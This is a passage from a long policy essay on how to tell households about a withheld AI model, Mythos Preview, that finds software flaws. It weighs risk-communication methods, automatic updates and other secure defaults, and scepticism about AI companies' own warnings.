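A communicator still needs to find out what a particular audience believes. M. Granger Morgan, Baruch Fischhoff and two colleagues developed a method for this, mostly at Carnegie Mellon University. It is based on the rule, stated in *Our Mental Models Approach* (Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues, 2001), that a message should concentrate on "the things that people need to know but do not already." In their experience, this rule is routinely broken by communicators, who ask technical experts what the public should hear, pass the draft around the office for approval, and blame the public when it misses the point.

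A mental model is a person's working picture of how something happens. Fischhoff and Kara Morgan describe the procedure in *Mental Models for Scientists Communicating With the Public* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2023). Researchers first ask the audience what they are trying to decide, and ask experts what bears on that decision. They diagram the experts' knowledge, with arrows from each factor to what it influences. They then hold open-ended interviews with lay people and compare their mental models with the diagram. The researchers add anything the experts missed, and write material to supply whatever lay people lack that matters to the decision. Finally, they ask people from the audience to think aloud while reading the draft, and revise it until it works.

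The interviews tend to turn up surprises. In Kenya, farmers would not use a disinfectant dip that made poultry safer to eat. Experts had not realised that customers were afraid of the disinfectant and didn't want to buy the birds. When researchers asked Americans about radon, they found that many thought it contaminated a house for years, like toxic waste, when it is readily fixed. Those people saw no reason to test because they believed a bad result would leave them stuck with a poisoned house. Witte's explanation was that people did not test because they weren't worried, and both explanations may be true of different households. But an official who assumed that everyone was complacent would have written a scarier warning, giving those who thought radon couldn't be fixed another reason not to test.

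The experts' diagram for a withheld AI capability would be short. It would lead from the flaw to the fix, the update and the restart, and show attackers exploiting the flaw during the patch gap. The couple control only the restart and the decision to replace a device that no longer gets updates.

Misreadings matter when they affect whether the couple restart their computers to install updates. The husband may think that "withheld" means safe. He needs to know that other companies' models are catching up, and that keeping a model private does nothing to fix the flaws in his laptop. The wife may think that nothing she does matters against such an AI. But in Anthropic's Windows tests the model worked by exploiting particular flaws, and once an update removes a flaw, no attacker can use it, however capable. It would still be wrong to tell her that updates make her safe, because they don't fix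 flaws that nobody has reported. If either of them imagines Mythos as a robot that wants to escape, the communicator can leave that alone, because it doesn't affect whether they restart.

These are guesses, and the method is meant to replace communicators' guesses. A survey of 960 Americans, conducted in August 2025, offers some evidence about where to start (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, April 2026). Each participant read about someone using an imaginary chatbot, for instance to find a recipe for a friend with a nut allergy. About half were asked what might go wrong. The most common answers were poor or unsatisfactory output (27.8%) and invented facts (26.7%). Participants rarely mentioned malicious use. Those who thought of physical harm, such as injury or death, tended to rate it as less likely than other kinds of harm.

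The survey's participants mostly thought of AI's dangers as a chatbot giving its user a bad answer. That makes it easy to conclude "I don't use it, so it can't hurt me", which is badly wrong about software flaws and probably appeals most to people who avoid chatbots. Warnings about hospitals and power grids may also strike readers as far-fetched. The survey can't settle either point. The researchers acknowledge that most of the stories cast the participant as the user, which may have kept malicious use out of mind. About 93% of participants already used generative AI, far more than in the general population, and none of the stories involved a withheld model or a hacked computer. An interviewer could find out more by reading a dozen pensioners the Glasswing announcement and asking what they would do next.

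Even a careful explanation of a risk may not help people decide what to do. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, tested this with 500 people who were asked about using chatbots for health questions. One group saw only a standard disclaimer. The others read cards on particular risks, some specific to health and some with an explanation of how the technology produces them. The cards lowered trust in chatbots by a little under half a standard deviation, a moderate effect, but did not make people more confident about when to rely on one. Participants who knew more about AI did gain confidence, while those who least enjoy analytical thinking lost some. The researchers measured what people reported, not what they later did, but the result casts doubt on the hope that an informed public will work out the right precaution for itself.

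### Which actions to recommend

If every warning needs an action, someone has to choose it, and many security professionals think officials and journalists have chosen badly for years. About a hundred of them signed *An Open Letter* (24 November 2025), including Jen Easterly and Ciaran Martin, former heads of the US and British government cybersecurity agencies, and senior security staff at Google and Microsoft. The signatories call catchy but inaccurate security advice "hacklore".

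The signatories want to retire six familiar tips: avoid public wifi, never scan QR codes, never charge a phone from a public USB port, turn off Bluetooth and the short-range wireless used for contactless payment, clear cookies regularly, and change passwords regularly. They know of no verified case of criminals stealing an ordinary person's data through a public charging port, known as juice jacking. They see no evidence that regular password changes reduce crime, and note that people who have to change their passwords often choose weaker ones or reuse old ones. Each tip is harmless enough alone, but people have limited time for security, and the signatories argue that these tips use it up. Within the campaign's first week, according to the Hacklore newsletter, the Times of London noted that the US Federal Communications Commission had taken down its page on juice jacking.

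People should update the devices and applications they use for important things such as email and banking, automatically where possible, and consider replacing any that no longer receive fixes. They should turn on a second login step for accounts that a criminal would value. They should also use a password manager to create and remember a long, random and different password for every account.

The letter appeared more than four months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and the signatories were judging by what criminals had done up to then. Wireless attacks, for instance, were rare partly because they took skill and special equipment. A model like Mythos Preview could make that skill easier to come by. But according to the letter, such attacks typically need a device without the latest updates, so its first recommendation would still protect against much of the danger.

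Four actions are also too many for one announcement. Witte advises offering simple actions that take little effort, and for a model that finds software flaws, that action is turning on automatic updates. A second login step protects against stolen passwords, a different problem that can have its own message another day.

### When the action is a token

An instruction to households can also shift responsibility onto them. Suppose a company builds a model that can break into a version of Windows that Microsoft sells, and two pensioners are told to restart their laptop. If they forget and lose their savings, the advice makes it easier for everyone else to say the pensioners were warned. The signatories of the hacklore letter saw this risk in their own recommendations, and wrote that the job of preventing harm lies with the makers of defective software, "not with over a billion users to modify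 their behavior."

When Li and colleagues' survey asked who should deal with the harms of generative AI, 48.9% of respondents named governments and regulators, 46.7% named AI companies, and 11.6% named users. If an announcement ends by asking readers to do something but doesn't say what the company is doing, many readers will think the company is shifting its responsibility onto them. Witte would count their anger as fear control, but some of it would be justified.

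People who want an action in every warning can answer part of this objection by requiring that the action reduce the danger described, and that the organisation also state what it has done itself and what the reader can't fix. Updating reduces the danger from flaws that already have a fix. Strong passwords, which CERT-In recommended in its Mythos advisory, are worthwhile but do nothing about a flaw in Windows. Firefox users could do nothing about flaws whose fixes were public but had not yet reached the browser, and only Mozilla could tell them that it was shortening the wait.

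If people act only when they believe an action works, an official who wants them to act has a reason to exaggerate how well it works. Witte insists that communicators must not persuade people that a risk is acceptable when it isn't, or when nobody knows. Exaggerating could also undermine later warnings, because someone whose fully updated phone was hacked would have good reason to ignore the next one.

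### Dangers with no household remedy

Households can do nothing useful about some dangers. If criminals use AI to shut down a hospital's computers, patients cannot keep the operating theatres open. If a model could help someone make a dangerous virus, a family could take precautions during an outbreak but could not prevent one. Read literally, the rule that every warning must come with an action would keep such warnings from the public, which is hard to reconcile with the neighbours' right to know about the chemical plant.

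Supporters of tying every warning to an action can still suggest sending warnings to people who can act on them. The governments that wrote to organisations in 2026 were right to do so about hospitals and water companies, but wrong to treat home laptops the same way. Supporters can also suggest telling people what to do if the worst happens, which is what 40% of those polled near the French reactors wanted. For example, a patient can keep a paper list of medicines and know which number to ring if the hospital's systems go down. These precautions won't stop an attack, but they cost nothing.

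Witte thinks regular information also helps, because people feel more in control when they know what is going on. She gives the example of a health department that tested private wells for contamination and told residents about each step before it happened. The discussion stayed on the water instead of turning into a quarrel about how officials had treated people. When there is uncertainty, she would admit what nobody knows and then set out whatever steps are known to reduce the danger.

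Political action is a weaker option to offer readers. A warning could urge people to ask their representatives for better-protected hospitals, and such pressure sometimes works. But readers consider whether a letter to a politician will help, just as they do with installing an update, and many doubt that it will. One participant in Li and colleagues' survey suggested a council of scientists and programmers to oversee AI, then added that the industry "has free range to just run right over consumers."

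When people can do nothing about a danger, it is honest to tell them so, along with who is responsible and when they will hear more. By Witte's theory, some will then put the subject out of their minds. That matters much less than it would with a warning about their laptops, since they have no precaution to neglect. The risk is that they will also ignore warnings they could act on. OpenAI's open letter of 27 August warned about hospitals and water plants alongside attacks on software in general, and a reader who stopped at the hospitals would have missed any advice that followed. A company with both kinds of news should publish the instruction about updates separately, before the rest.

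## The case for protecting people by default instead of persuading them

People who favour protection by default want companies and governments to work towards devices that protect users without anyone having to warn them. If the couple's laptop installed its updates at three in the morning and had everything open again by breakfast, nobody would need to warn them about the restart. Supporters of this approach think even a well-written announcement about Mythos Preview would have been the wrong tool, because a message has to reach millions of people, convince them and catch them at a convenient moment, while a software company can change one setting for all of them. A secure default is a protective setting that applies unless the user turns it off. For software flaws, the most important one is automatic updating.

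### A minute a day

In *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009), Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research used arithmetic to argue that most people who ignored security advice were making a sensible decision. Security experts used to assume that these people were lazy or didn't understand the danger.

Herley calculated the cost of following the advice to inspect web addresses for signs of phishing, in which criminals use fake websites to steal passwords. About 180 million American adults were online at the time, and he valued their time at $14.50 an hour, twice the minimum wage. If each spent a minute a day reading addresses, the time would be worth $15.9 billion a year. He had earlier estimated that phishing cost Americans $60 million a year in direct losses. Even if the advice prevented all of those losses, it would cost about 265 times what it saved.

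Victims lose time as well as money, so Herley repeated the sum in minutes. He took it that 0.37% of users fell for phishing in a year and that each of them spent ten hours clearing up. Spread across everybody, that is 2.2 minutes per person per year, against 365 minutes for the advice. His general rule is that a precaution is worthwhile only if

cost < Δp × H

where H is the harm a victim suffers and Δp is the amount by which the precaution lowers the yearly chance of becoming one. Experts tend to describe H, the emptied account. Ordinary users have a better feel for how small p is, because they and nearly everyone they know have ignored the advice for years without coming to harm. American users had even less reason to worry about stolen money, since federal rules capped a customer's liability for an unauthorised transfer at $50 if the customer reported it within two days.

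Like the hacklore signatories 16 years later, Herley thought that each new tip competes with the old ones. The US government's computer emergency team offered home users 51 security tips, each linked to at least a page of text. Many were sound, and Herley wrote that most security advice is beneficial by itself. He also wrote that readers should not take his paper as encouragement to ignore security advice.

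Herley's numbers are out of date. In 2024 Americans reported more than $16 billion in losses from internet crime to the FBI, and although phishing in Herley's sense accounts for only a small part of that, spending a minute a day on precautions no longer looks absurd beside the total. His sum also counts a loss of $50,000 to one person the same as a loss of one dollar to each of 50,000 people, yet people buy insurance because they would much rather have the second. Pensioners and others living on savings may reasonably spend more time on precautions than the average loss would justify.

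The rule is still useful for comparing precautions. Suppose the monthly Windows restart takes five minutes of the couple's attention, or an hour a year, and an infected laptop would take up Herley's ten hours. Restarting by hand then saves them time only if it cuts their yearly chance of infection by more than ten percentage points, and nobody has shown that it does. Turning on automatic updating might take two minutes, once. Over five years, the setting saves time on average if it prevents an infection in more than one household in 1,500 each year. If the manufacturer turns the setting on at the factory, the couple spend no time on it.

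### Blaming the user

Designers had come to a similar view ten years earlier by asking people about their passwords. In *Users Are Not the Enemy*, Adams and Sasse (1999) collected 139 questionnaires and then interviewed 30 people at a technology company and a construction company. Half of the questionnaire respondents admitted writing their passwords down, and the other half left the question blank.

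The security departments saw this as carelessness, but the interviews suggested that their own rules had caused much of it. One employee wrote his password down because he had to change it every month. Others chose passwords that were easy to guess, or added a number to the old one. Having to work around one rule lowered people's respect for the rest. The departments then concluded that staff were inherently insecure, told them as little as possible and brought in stricter rules that took even more effort to follow.

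Adams and Sasse concluded that security mechanisms have to fit the way people work, which supports the case for good defaults. But they also wanted security staff to explain much more, so their advice doesn't support relying on defaults alone. Most of the people they studied took care when they could see a reason to, and employees at the construction company, where the threats were obvious, looked after their own passwords very well.

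### Secure by design

Governments took up the idea in April 2023. *Joint Guidance* (2023), from New Zealand's NCSC, announced principles for "security-by-design and -default" that the NCSC had published with partner agencies abroad. Security by design means the maker plans for attacks while building the product. Security by default means the buyer gets the protection without having to find it, switch it on or pay extra for it. Software firms often supply a "hardening guide", a list of settings customers should change to make a product safe. The agencies wanted firms to sell the product with the safe settings already on and instead supply a "loosening guide" that explains the risk of relaxing each one.

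The principles were voluntary, but some of the same ideas have since become law. Since April 2024, British law has banned easily guessed default passwords on connected consumer devices and required makers to state how long they will supply security updates. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act goes further and will require manufacturers, from December 2027, to turn on automatic security updates by default where the product allows it, with an easy way to opt out.

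Britain's National Cyber Security Centre applied the principle to organisations when it advised them on the patch wave, asking them to adopt an "update by default" approach, according to National Technology News' *NCSC urges organisations to prepare for ‘vulnerability patch wave’*. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”* reported that the request covered devices with built-in computers as well as office machines. The agency had first called for such policies in guidance that The Stack's *NCSC vuln management guide details why to update by default* described. Organisations could still decline an update, but the business, rather than the security team, had to answer for the risk. A household default works in much the same way, because the owner has to decide only if she wants less protection.

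In May, six weeks after the Glasswing announcement, Anthropic also advised software developers to make updates as easy as possible to install and to be more persistent with users still running software with known flaws.

### How an update installs itself

*Why Silent Updates Boost Security* (Duebendorfer and Frei, 2009) divides software updating into four steps: detecting an update, downloading it, installing it, and starting to run the new version. At each step the software can continue automatically or wait for the user.

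When Google's Chrome browser was new, it needed the user only for the last step of an update. It checked for updates every five hours, even when it was closed. Google's servers offered a new version to only some of the computers that checked, and Google could raise that proportion as the release went on. Such a staged rollout spreads the load and gives engineers a chance to stop a faulty version before everyone has it. Chrome installed the update in the background while the old version kept running, and switched to the new one the next time the user started the browser.

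Duebendorfer, who worked at Google, and Frei measured the results from the version numbers that browsers send to websites. For each browser, they recorded what share of daily users of Google's sites had the newest release 21 days after it came out.

| Browser | What the user had to do in 2009 | Best share on the new version after 21 days |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | Restart the browser at some point | 97% |
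| Firefox | Accept the update with one click and let the browser restart | 85% |
| Safari | Approve the update, sometimes along with others for the whole computer | 53% |
| Opera | Download the browser again and make about ten choices | 24% |

The ranking almost exactly follows the amount of work that updating required of users. The comparison isn't a clean experiment, because the browsers had different users and some of Safari's newer versions would install only on computers with recent system updates. Firefox was also ahead of Chrome for the first five days, most likely because Firefox interrupted people with a prompt to restart and Chrome, in 2009, did not. Chrome users could go for weeks with the new version installed but not running. Duebendorfer and Frei, who favored silent updates, still recommended adding a gentle reminder.

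*The Attack of the Clones* (Nappa, Johnson and colleagues, 2015) measured the effect on a larger scale, using the security firm Symantec's records to follow 1,593 flaws in ten Windows programs across 8.4 million computers over five years. Half of the vulnerable computers had a fix within 27 days where updates were silent, and within 41 days where the user had to act. After Adobe Reader, Flash and Firefox switched to silent updates during the study, the wait fell from 97 days to 62 for Reader, from 158 to 107 for Flash and from 26 to 20 for Firefox.

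Those gains are worth having, but they are smaller than they appear from the browser figures. Duebendorfer and Frei counted only browsers in use. Nappa and colleagues also counted unused copies left on the disk, and found that Chrome's updates took 246 days to reach 90% of vulnerable computers. Attackers can sometimes open these unused copies, as Nappa and colleagues showed with old Adobe software.

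Among 369 computers that probably belonged to security analysts, judging by the specialist tools on them, half had a fix within 18 days, compared with 45 days for users in general. Knowledge evidently helps, but if professionals needed 18 days, a public campaign is unlikely to get pensioners to act within the few hours that Mythos Preview needed to build an exploit.

The largest change came when Microsoft turned on automatic updating by default in Windows. According to earlier research that Nappa and colleagues cite, the share of users with every available update rose from under 5% to 90%, and four in five users received a new fix within 24 hours of its release. It is hard to think of a public information campaign that has changed behaviour as much.

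### Removing the restart

People don't always start running a fix as soon as they receive it. In *Dynamic Software Updates for Unmodified Browsers through Multi-Version Execution* (2021), computer scientists reported that a new version of Chrome or Firefox still took about two weeks to overtake the old one and about four to reach its peak use. They attributed the delay partly to people's fear of losing what they had open. To address this, they built Sinatra, a prototype that keeps the old browser working while it copies everything into the new one. The user then switches to the new browser, or closes it if something has gone wrong.

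Another method, hotpatching, changes a running program in the computer's memory, so the fix takes effect at once. Computer Weekly's *UK's NCSC warns of 'wave of patches'* reports that Britain's agency told organisations to prefer it where they could. Microsoft began turning it on by default with its May 2026 update, but according to an NHS Digital alert, the change applies to eligible devices managed through Intune, a tool organisations use to run their staff's computers. The couple still have to restart because they don't have an IT department to manage their computer this way.

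The interviews in Tiefenau, Häring and colleagues (2020), *Security, Availability, and Multiple Information Sources*, suggest how much difference this could make. One system administrator had updated his company's machines three times a year because each update took them out of service. After moving to a newer operating system that could update with almost no interruption, he updated them once a week. He had always known that updates mattered. He was one of only seven people interviewed, but his case fits Herley's rule, since updating became less disruptive while its benefit stayed the same.

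Some updates will wait until home computers can do the same. Windows tries to restart outside its owner's usual hours, but it can't do that on a laptop left in a drawer overnight with a flat battery. Full storage, which Meredith warned her readers about, can also block an update. Automatic updating also can't deliver a fix that nobody has written. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, and they had fixed 75. Some maintainers, who are often volunteers, had asked the company to slow down.

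### Windows 10 and other devices that no longer get updates

Defaults protect people with old equipment least. Microsoft ended normal support for Windows 10 on 14 October 2025, and many computers that run it can't move to Windows 11, which requires a security chip and a fairly recent processor. Their owners may notice no difference, because a Windows 10 laptop still turns on and opens the bank's website.

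Microsoft's *Windows 10 Consumer Extended Security Updates (ESU)* describes a scheme that gives owners critical and important security updates for the final version of Windows 10, but no other repairs and no technical support. Office Watch's *Windows 10 Support Extended Again* points out that this is the only way households can keep receiving fixes. Owners have to enrol, and Licensing School's *Windows 10 ESUs for consumers* lists three ways: synchronising the computer's settings with Microsoft's servers, spending 1,000 of the company's reward points, or paying $30. In the European Economic Area, being signed in with a Microsoft account is enough.

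Automatic updating raised uptake among Windows users from 5% to 90%. Microsoft then replaced it, for people with the oldest computers, with a scheme they had to hear about and join. In June 2026 the company extended the free updates by a year, to October 2027. People who had already enrolled got the extra year automatically. The others would have had to find out for themselves, because Microsoft made the change by editing a support page and did not announce it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft extends free Windows 10 security updates for a second year*. A supporter of secure defaults would ask why Microsoft didn't enrol every Windows 10 computer unless its owner objected.

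Old phones, routers and cameras have the same problem, often with no paid extension available. Nobody can protect them by changing a setting. The new European law will require their makers to supply updates for longer, at least five years in most cases, but that won't protect a router bought in 2017.

### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent an automatic update to the organisations that use its software, and Windows computers that received it crashed and could not restart properly. The company withdrew the faulty file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that the file had disabled 8.5 million machines by then. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and many doctors' surgeries in England could not open their patients' records. Withdrawing the file did not repair computers that could no longer start, so in many offices staff had to go from desk to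 desk and delete it by hand.

CrowdStrike released new versions of its program in stages, and customers could choose to stay a version behind. The faulty file was a different kind of update, a small set of data about new attack methods, which the company sent to everyone at once to keep up with attackers. An automatic check should have caught the error, but the check was also faulty. CrowdStrike later promised to release these files in stages too.

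The outage is a strong objection to having every device update itself, because one supplier's mistake can do as much damage as an attack. Supporters of defaults can answer that releasing the update in stages would have confined the damage to a small number of machines. But if attackers can turn a fix into an exploit within hours, a staged release leaves the last people to receive the fix exposed while the supplier checks for faults. A supplier therefore has to weigh the chance that an update is faulty against the chance that somebody exploits the flaw before the update reaches everyone, and faster exploits favour a quicker release.

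CrowdStrike sells mainly to organisations, so its faulty update didn't put the couple's laptop at risk, but it might have disrupted their flight or doctor's appointment. Even counting such failures, automatic updating probably leaves households better off, though nobody seems to have compared the total benefits and harms.

### Fraud

Software updates can't stop a man who phones a woman, says he is from her bank and persuades her to move her savings to a "safe" account. She makes the payment herself, on a fully updated laptop, and every security feature works as designed. Better AI makes such calls more convincing, so the part of the danger that defaults can't prevent may well be growing.

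Banks can protect customers without relying on them to spot a scam. They can delay an unusual payment, or check that the name on the receiving account matches the one the customer typed. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had helped one of its partner banks stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million, after a criminal broke into a customer's email and made fake phone calls. Since October 2024, British rules have made banks refund many customers whom fraudsters trick into sending money, up to £85,000 per claim, which gives banks a reason to invest in these checks. But a bank that questions every large payment will annoy customers making legitimate ones, and a determined fraudster coaches the victim on what to tell the bank. So at some point the victim has to recognise the lie, or at least hang up and ring back on a number she knows.

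### Which messages remain

For software flaws, people who favour defaults would limit public communication to a few requests: leave automatic updating on, restart when the device asks, and replace or enrol anything that no longer gets fixes. *Why Installing Software Updates Protects You from Cyber Threats*, government advice from the Northern Ireland Cyber Security Centre, puts the last request well: "If it is too old to update, it is time to replace it."

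Default protections would also change who sends the message. Herley advised aiming security education at the people most at risk, because everyone else spends time on it and gains nothing. Microsoft can tell which computers still run Windows 10 without extended updates, and can put a notice on those screens alone. A newspaper or government advert reaches people whose laptops updated last night as well as people whose laptops haven't had a fix for a year, and neither group can tell from it whether their own laptop is up to date.

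Fraudsters imitate on-screen messages with pop-ups that claim a computer is out of date and give a number to ring. A notice from Microsoft that recommends buying a new computer can also look like an advertisement, and in part it is one. A public agency with nothing to sell could help by telling people that genuine Windows updates appear under Settings and never come by telephone. It could also tell Windows 10 owners that enrolling takes about two minutes and is free for most of them, which could save some pensioners from having to buy a new laptop until October 2027.

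## The case for discounting warnings from AI companies

Sceptics see an AI company's announcement that its model is too dangerous to release like Microsoft's advice to buy a new laptop. It may be sound, but it is also an advertisement. People who read that Anthropic has built a model able to break into every major operating system learn about a danger, but also that Anthropic builds remarkable models. Sceptics think the public should not become more alarmed on a company's word alone, and that journalists and officials should wait for someone without a stake to check the claim.

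### Fear as a sales pitch

Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, introduced the word "criti-hype" in 2021. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on regulating AI that can't do what its makers promise, defines it as criticism that depends on the hype about a technology and adds to it. A critic who warns that a product will ruin society has accepted the seller's claim that the product works. The paper's example is emotion AI, software that supposedly reads people's feelings. Early drafts of the European Union's AI Act concentrated on the far-fetched danger of mass emotional manipulation, until campaigners drew attention to the harm such software was already doing.

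Vinsel aimed his argument at critics, but a company that warns about its own product is both seller and critic, and it benefits directly. According to *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023), talk of AI destroying humanity helps technology companies by making their products seem powerful, giving executives more say over regulation, drawing attention away from disputes over copyright and surveillance, and attracting investors. A claim that a model can break into Windows is much narrower than a prediction of extinction, and outsiders can eventually test it, but it benefits the company in similar ways.

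OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing" over Mythos Preview. He compared it to building a bomb and then selling a $100 million shelter to chosen customers, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. But the $100 million in Anthropic's announcement was the value of the free usage it offered its partners, and Altman conceded that some of the safety concerns were real. His complaint is also weakened by OpenAI's own decision to restrict its cybersecurity model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, which Tech Brew's *Calculated risks* reported came a week after Anthropic's announcement.

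OpenAI's open letter of 27 August raises the same suspicion, because the company released Astra a week later. OpenAI could say it was giving defenders notice, but readers had no way to tell whether the letter was part of a launch campaign.

The sums at stake are large. Once the free credits ran out, Anthropic planned to charge its partners $25 for every million tokens (fragments of words) that Mythos Preview read and $125 for every million it wrote. In November 2026 the company raised about $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, according to the Associated Press. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry, had already noted that Anthropic's valuation jumped after the April warning. The timing doesn't prove that the warning caused the increase, because a model that finds thousands of software flaws is also a better product.

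### GPT-2

Sceptics often cite GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*. It wrote by repeatedly predicting the next word, which it had learned to do from 8 million web pages. Its largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. OpenAI released only a version about a twelfth of that size and withheld the full model, the training data and the training code.

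OpenAI expected people to use such models to write misleading news, impersonate others online, fill social media with abusive or faked posts, and produce spam and phishing messages. It said the public would need to be more sceptical of what they read online. It called the decision an experiment in responsible disclosure and admitted it wasn't sure the decision was right.

A few journalists had access to the full model before the announcement, and headlines such as "Brace for the robot apocalypse" followed. EFF, an American digital-rights group, complained that OpenAI had listed risks in bullet points without seriously assessing them, while withholding the model from researchers who could have done so. It also objected to the phrase "responsible disclosure" (another name for coordinated disclosure), because no company could issue a fix for fake news and OpenAI had set no date for releasing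 the model.

OpenAI then released GPT-2 in stages, with a 355-million-parameter version in May, a 774-million-parameter version in August and the full model in November, while outside partners studied it. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained versions to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies. Cornell University researchers asked people how credible they found the text, and the largest version scored 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next largest. OpenAI took the small difference as a reason to release the full model, and reported no strong evidence of misuse up to that point. By August it had also spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, so keeping the model private gave less and less protection.

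*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI monitored websites and forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate campaigns. Some people there discussed misusing GPT-2, but they showed little technical understanding, and there was less of this discussion by May. The researchers believed press coverage of the GPT-2 announcement had prompted it. OpenAI's warning had apparently reached the people it was worried about, though no misuse seems to have followed.

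The forecast has held up. Tech Brew judged in April 2026 that the fears of fake news, spam and impersonation had proved well-founded, though it gave no figures. CERT-In's advice to individuals about Mythos covered much the same dangers as OpenAI's list from seven years earlier. But little of the harm came from GPT-2. Companies including OpenAI later made much more capable models available to anyone. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* describes how the industry stopped withholding models and instead tested them, added safeguards and released them.

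People who laughed at the 2019 warning were therefore right about the model but wrong about the technology. Sceptics conclude instead that a company can sincerely worry about a technology and keep building it. As evidence, Marcus notes in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* that Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark all signed the 2019 post and later helped found Anthropic. Marcus thinks they have repeated one routine ever since: "Scare, hype, release."

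He was writing in June, when Anthropic had begun selling a version of Mythos with added safeguards, two months after calling the model too dangerous for the public. Anthropic had said from the start that it hoped to release models of this class once it could do so safely. But on 22 May it wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent severe misuse. Its customers couldn't tell whether it had made very fast progress in the next few weeks or had overstated the problem.

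### Doubts about Mythos

Security experts raised doubts about Anthropic's Mythos model within days. Schneier (2026), in *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, called the announcement "very much a PR play" and said it had worked, because reporters were repeating Anthropic's points without questioning them. Peter Swire, a cybersecurity professor at Georgia Tech who advised two US presidents, said in Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model* that many professors in his field considered the model "pretty much more of the same". He also said that security vendors and companies' security chiefs have their own reasons to stress the worst outcome. Ciaran Martin, the former head of Britain's cybersecurity agency, thought Mythos was important but unlikely to be the end of the world, and said that organisations rarely lose money by predicting calamity.

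The most popular evidence against Anthropic came from Aisle, an AI security firm, which reported that small, freely available models could detect several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised. But the tests differed in an important way, as Nolan (2026) explained in *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos*. Aisle's researchers gave the models only the pieces of code they already knew contained the flaws. Mythos had apparently searched whole programs, and locating the right few lines among millions is much of the work of finding a flaw. Aisle also had a stake in the result, since an AI security firm stands to gain if customers conclude that they can do without Mythos.

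Sceptics can be as careless as the reporters they criticise. The computer scientist and author Cal Newport wrote in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* that the head of the AI company Hugging Face had repeated Anthropic's findings with cheap models, and that the researcher Stanislav Fort had done something similar. A reader commented that both were describing Aisle's experiment. Newport also called Mythos solid incremental progress, because it scored 83.1% on a cybersecurity benchmark, compared with 66.6% for Anthropic's previous best model. In a different test, exploiting flaws in Firefox, the older model succeeded twice in several hundred attempts and Mythos succeeded 181 times. Anthropic preferred the second comparison. Newport concluded that people should almost entirely discount what AI companies claim until someone else can verify it.

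Anthropic held the information that would have settled much of the doubt about its warning. *Mythos Sets the World on Edge*, published on Schneier on Security, singled out the missing rate of false alarms. Anthropic had said that security contractors agreed with the model's severity rating in 89% of the 198 cases they reviewed, but not how often the model reported a flaw that didn't exist. A model that raises thousands of false alarms needs skilled people to sort through them, which makes it less useful to an amateur criminal.

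On 22 May Anthropic supplied part of the answer. Reviewers, mostly from six independent security firms, had checked 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview rated as serious. Of these, 90.6% were real flaws, but only 62.4% were as serious as the model had estimated. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, on 8 June, Schneier still complained that few of the flaws had a fix and that Anthropic was asking for trust while withholding the details. He also wrote that it was "just not true" that Mythos found flaws better than other models. A reader replied that Schneier couldn't know that either without the missing data.

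### Whose systems come first

Schneier's other objection applies even if Anthropic didn't exaggerate. Anthropic chose the 50 or so organisations in Project Glasswing. It sensibly picked the makers of the most widely used software, but that left out much of the software in medical devices, regional banks and factories. On his site, Schneier credited the company with trying to act responsibly, but objected that a private firm was deciding which parts of the world's infrastructure to defend first, and that if it missed something in a hospital's software, people who never had a say would suffer the consequences.

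This objection is stronger if Anthropic's claims are true. A regional bank loses little by being left out if Mythos is mostly hype, but if the model is as good as Anthropic says, Anthropic's choice of partners affects whose savings are safe.

Anthropic could not decide freely who could use its model. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* reported that the US administration was resisting Anthropic's plan to give another 70 organisations access, and that European governments were asking why an American company should make decisions that affected their security. Some developers of open-source software wanted Anthropic to release the model so that every defender could use it. That would have given it to attackers on the same day, while thousands of flaws were still unfixed.

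### What withholding costs

Companies can reply that if they only wanted publicity, they could get it much more cheaply. A model that only 50 organisations may use earns less than one on general sale, and OpenAI gave up all sales of GPT-6.1 Astra when it shelved the model in September. Alarm can also have consequences that a company doesn't control and wouldn't want, such as the US government's June ban on foreign users of Mythos.

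*AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) offers a weaker reply. Critics had accused Elon Musk of raising fears about AI to sell his products, and the survey answers that two years before the accusation, he gave $10 million to keep AI beneficial. The gift suggests that he was sincere at the time, but someone can believe a warning and also profit from it.

Withholding a model costs a company sales, but the loss may be small. Weeks of news coverage could make up for two months of lost sales to the public, and the partners were prospective customers. Shelving a model with no release date is harder to explain as marketing.

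### What later events bore out

The strongest support for Anthropic came from Mozilla. Its engineers had already used an earlier Anthropic model to find and fix 22 security flaws in Firefox. With an early version of Mythos Preview they found 271, and Firefox 150 included the fixes. Schneier, despite his complaints about publicity, called this "an extraordinary number" in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*. Mozilla was working with Anthropic, so it was not a neutral source, but a browser maker has little reason to invent flaws in its own product.

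Mozilla said that an elite human researcher could have found any of these flaws, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. That fits the view of experts who called Mythos an expected step. But nobody had found them, and even ordinary flaws left Firefox users exposed. In *The zero-days are numbered*, Mozilla concluded that defenders finally had a chance to win.

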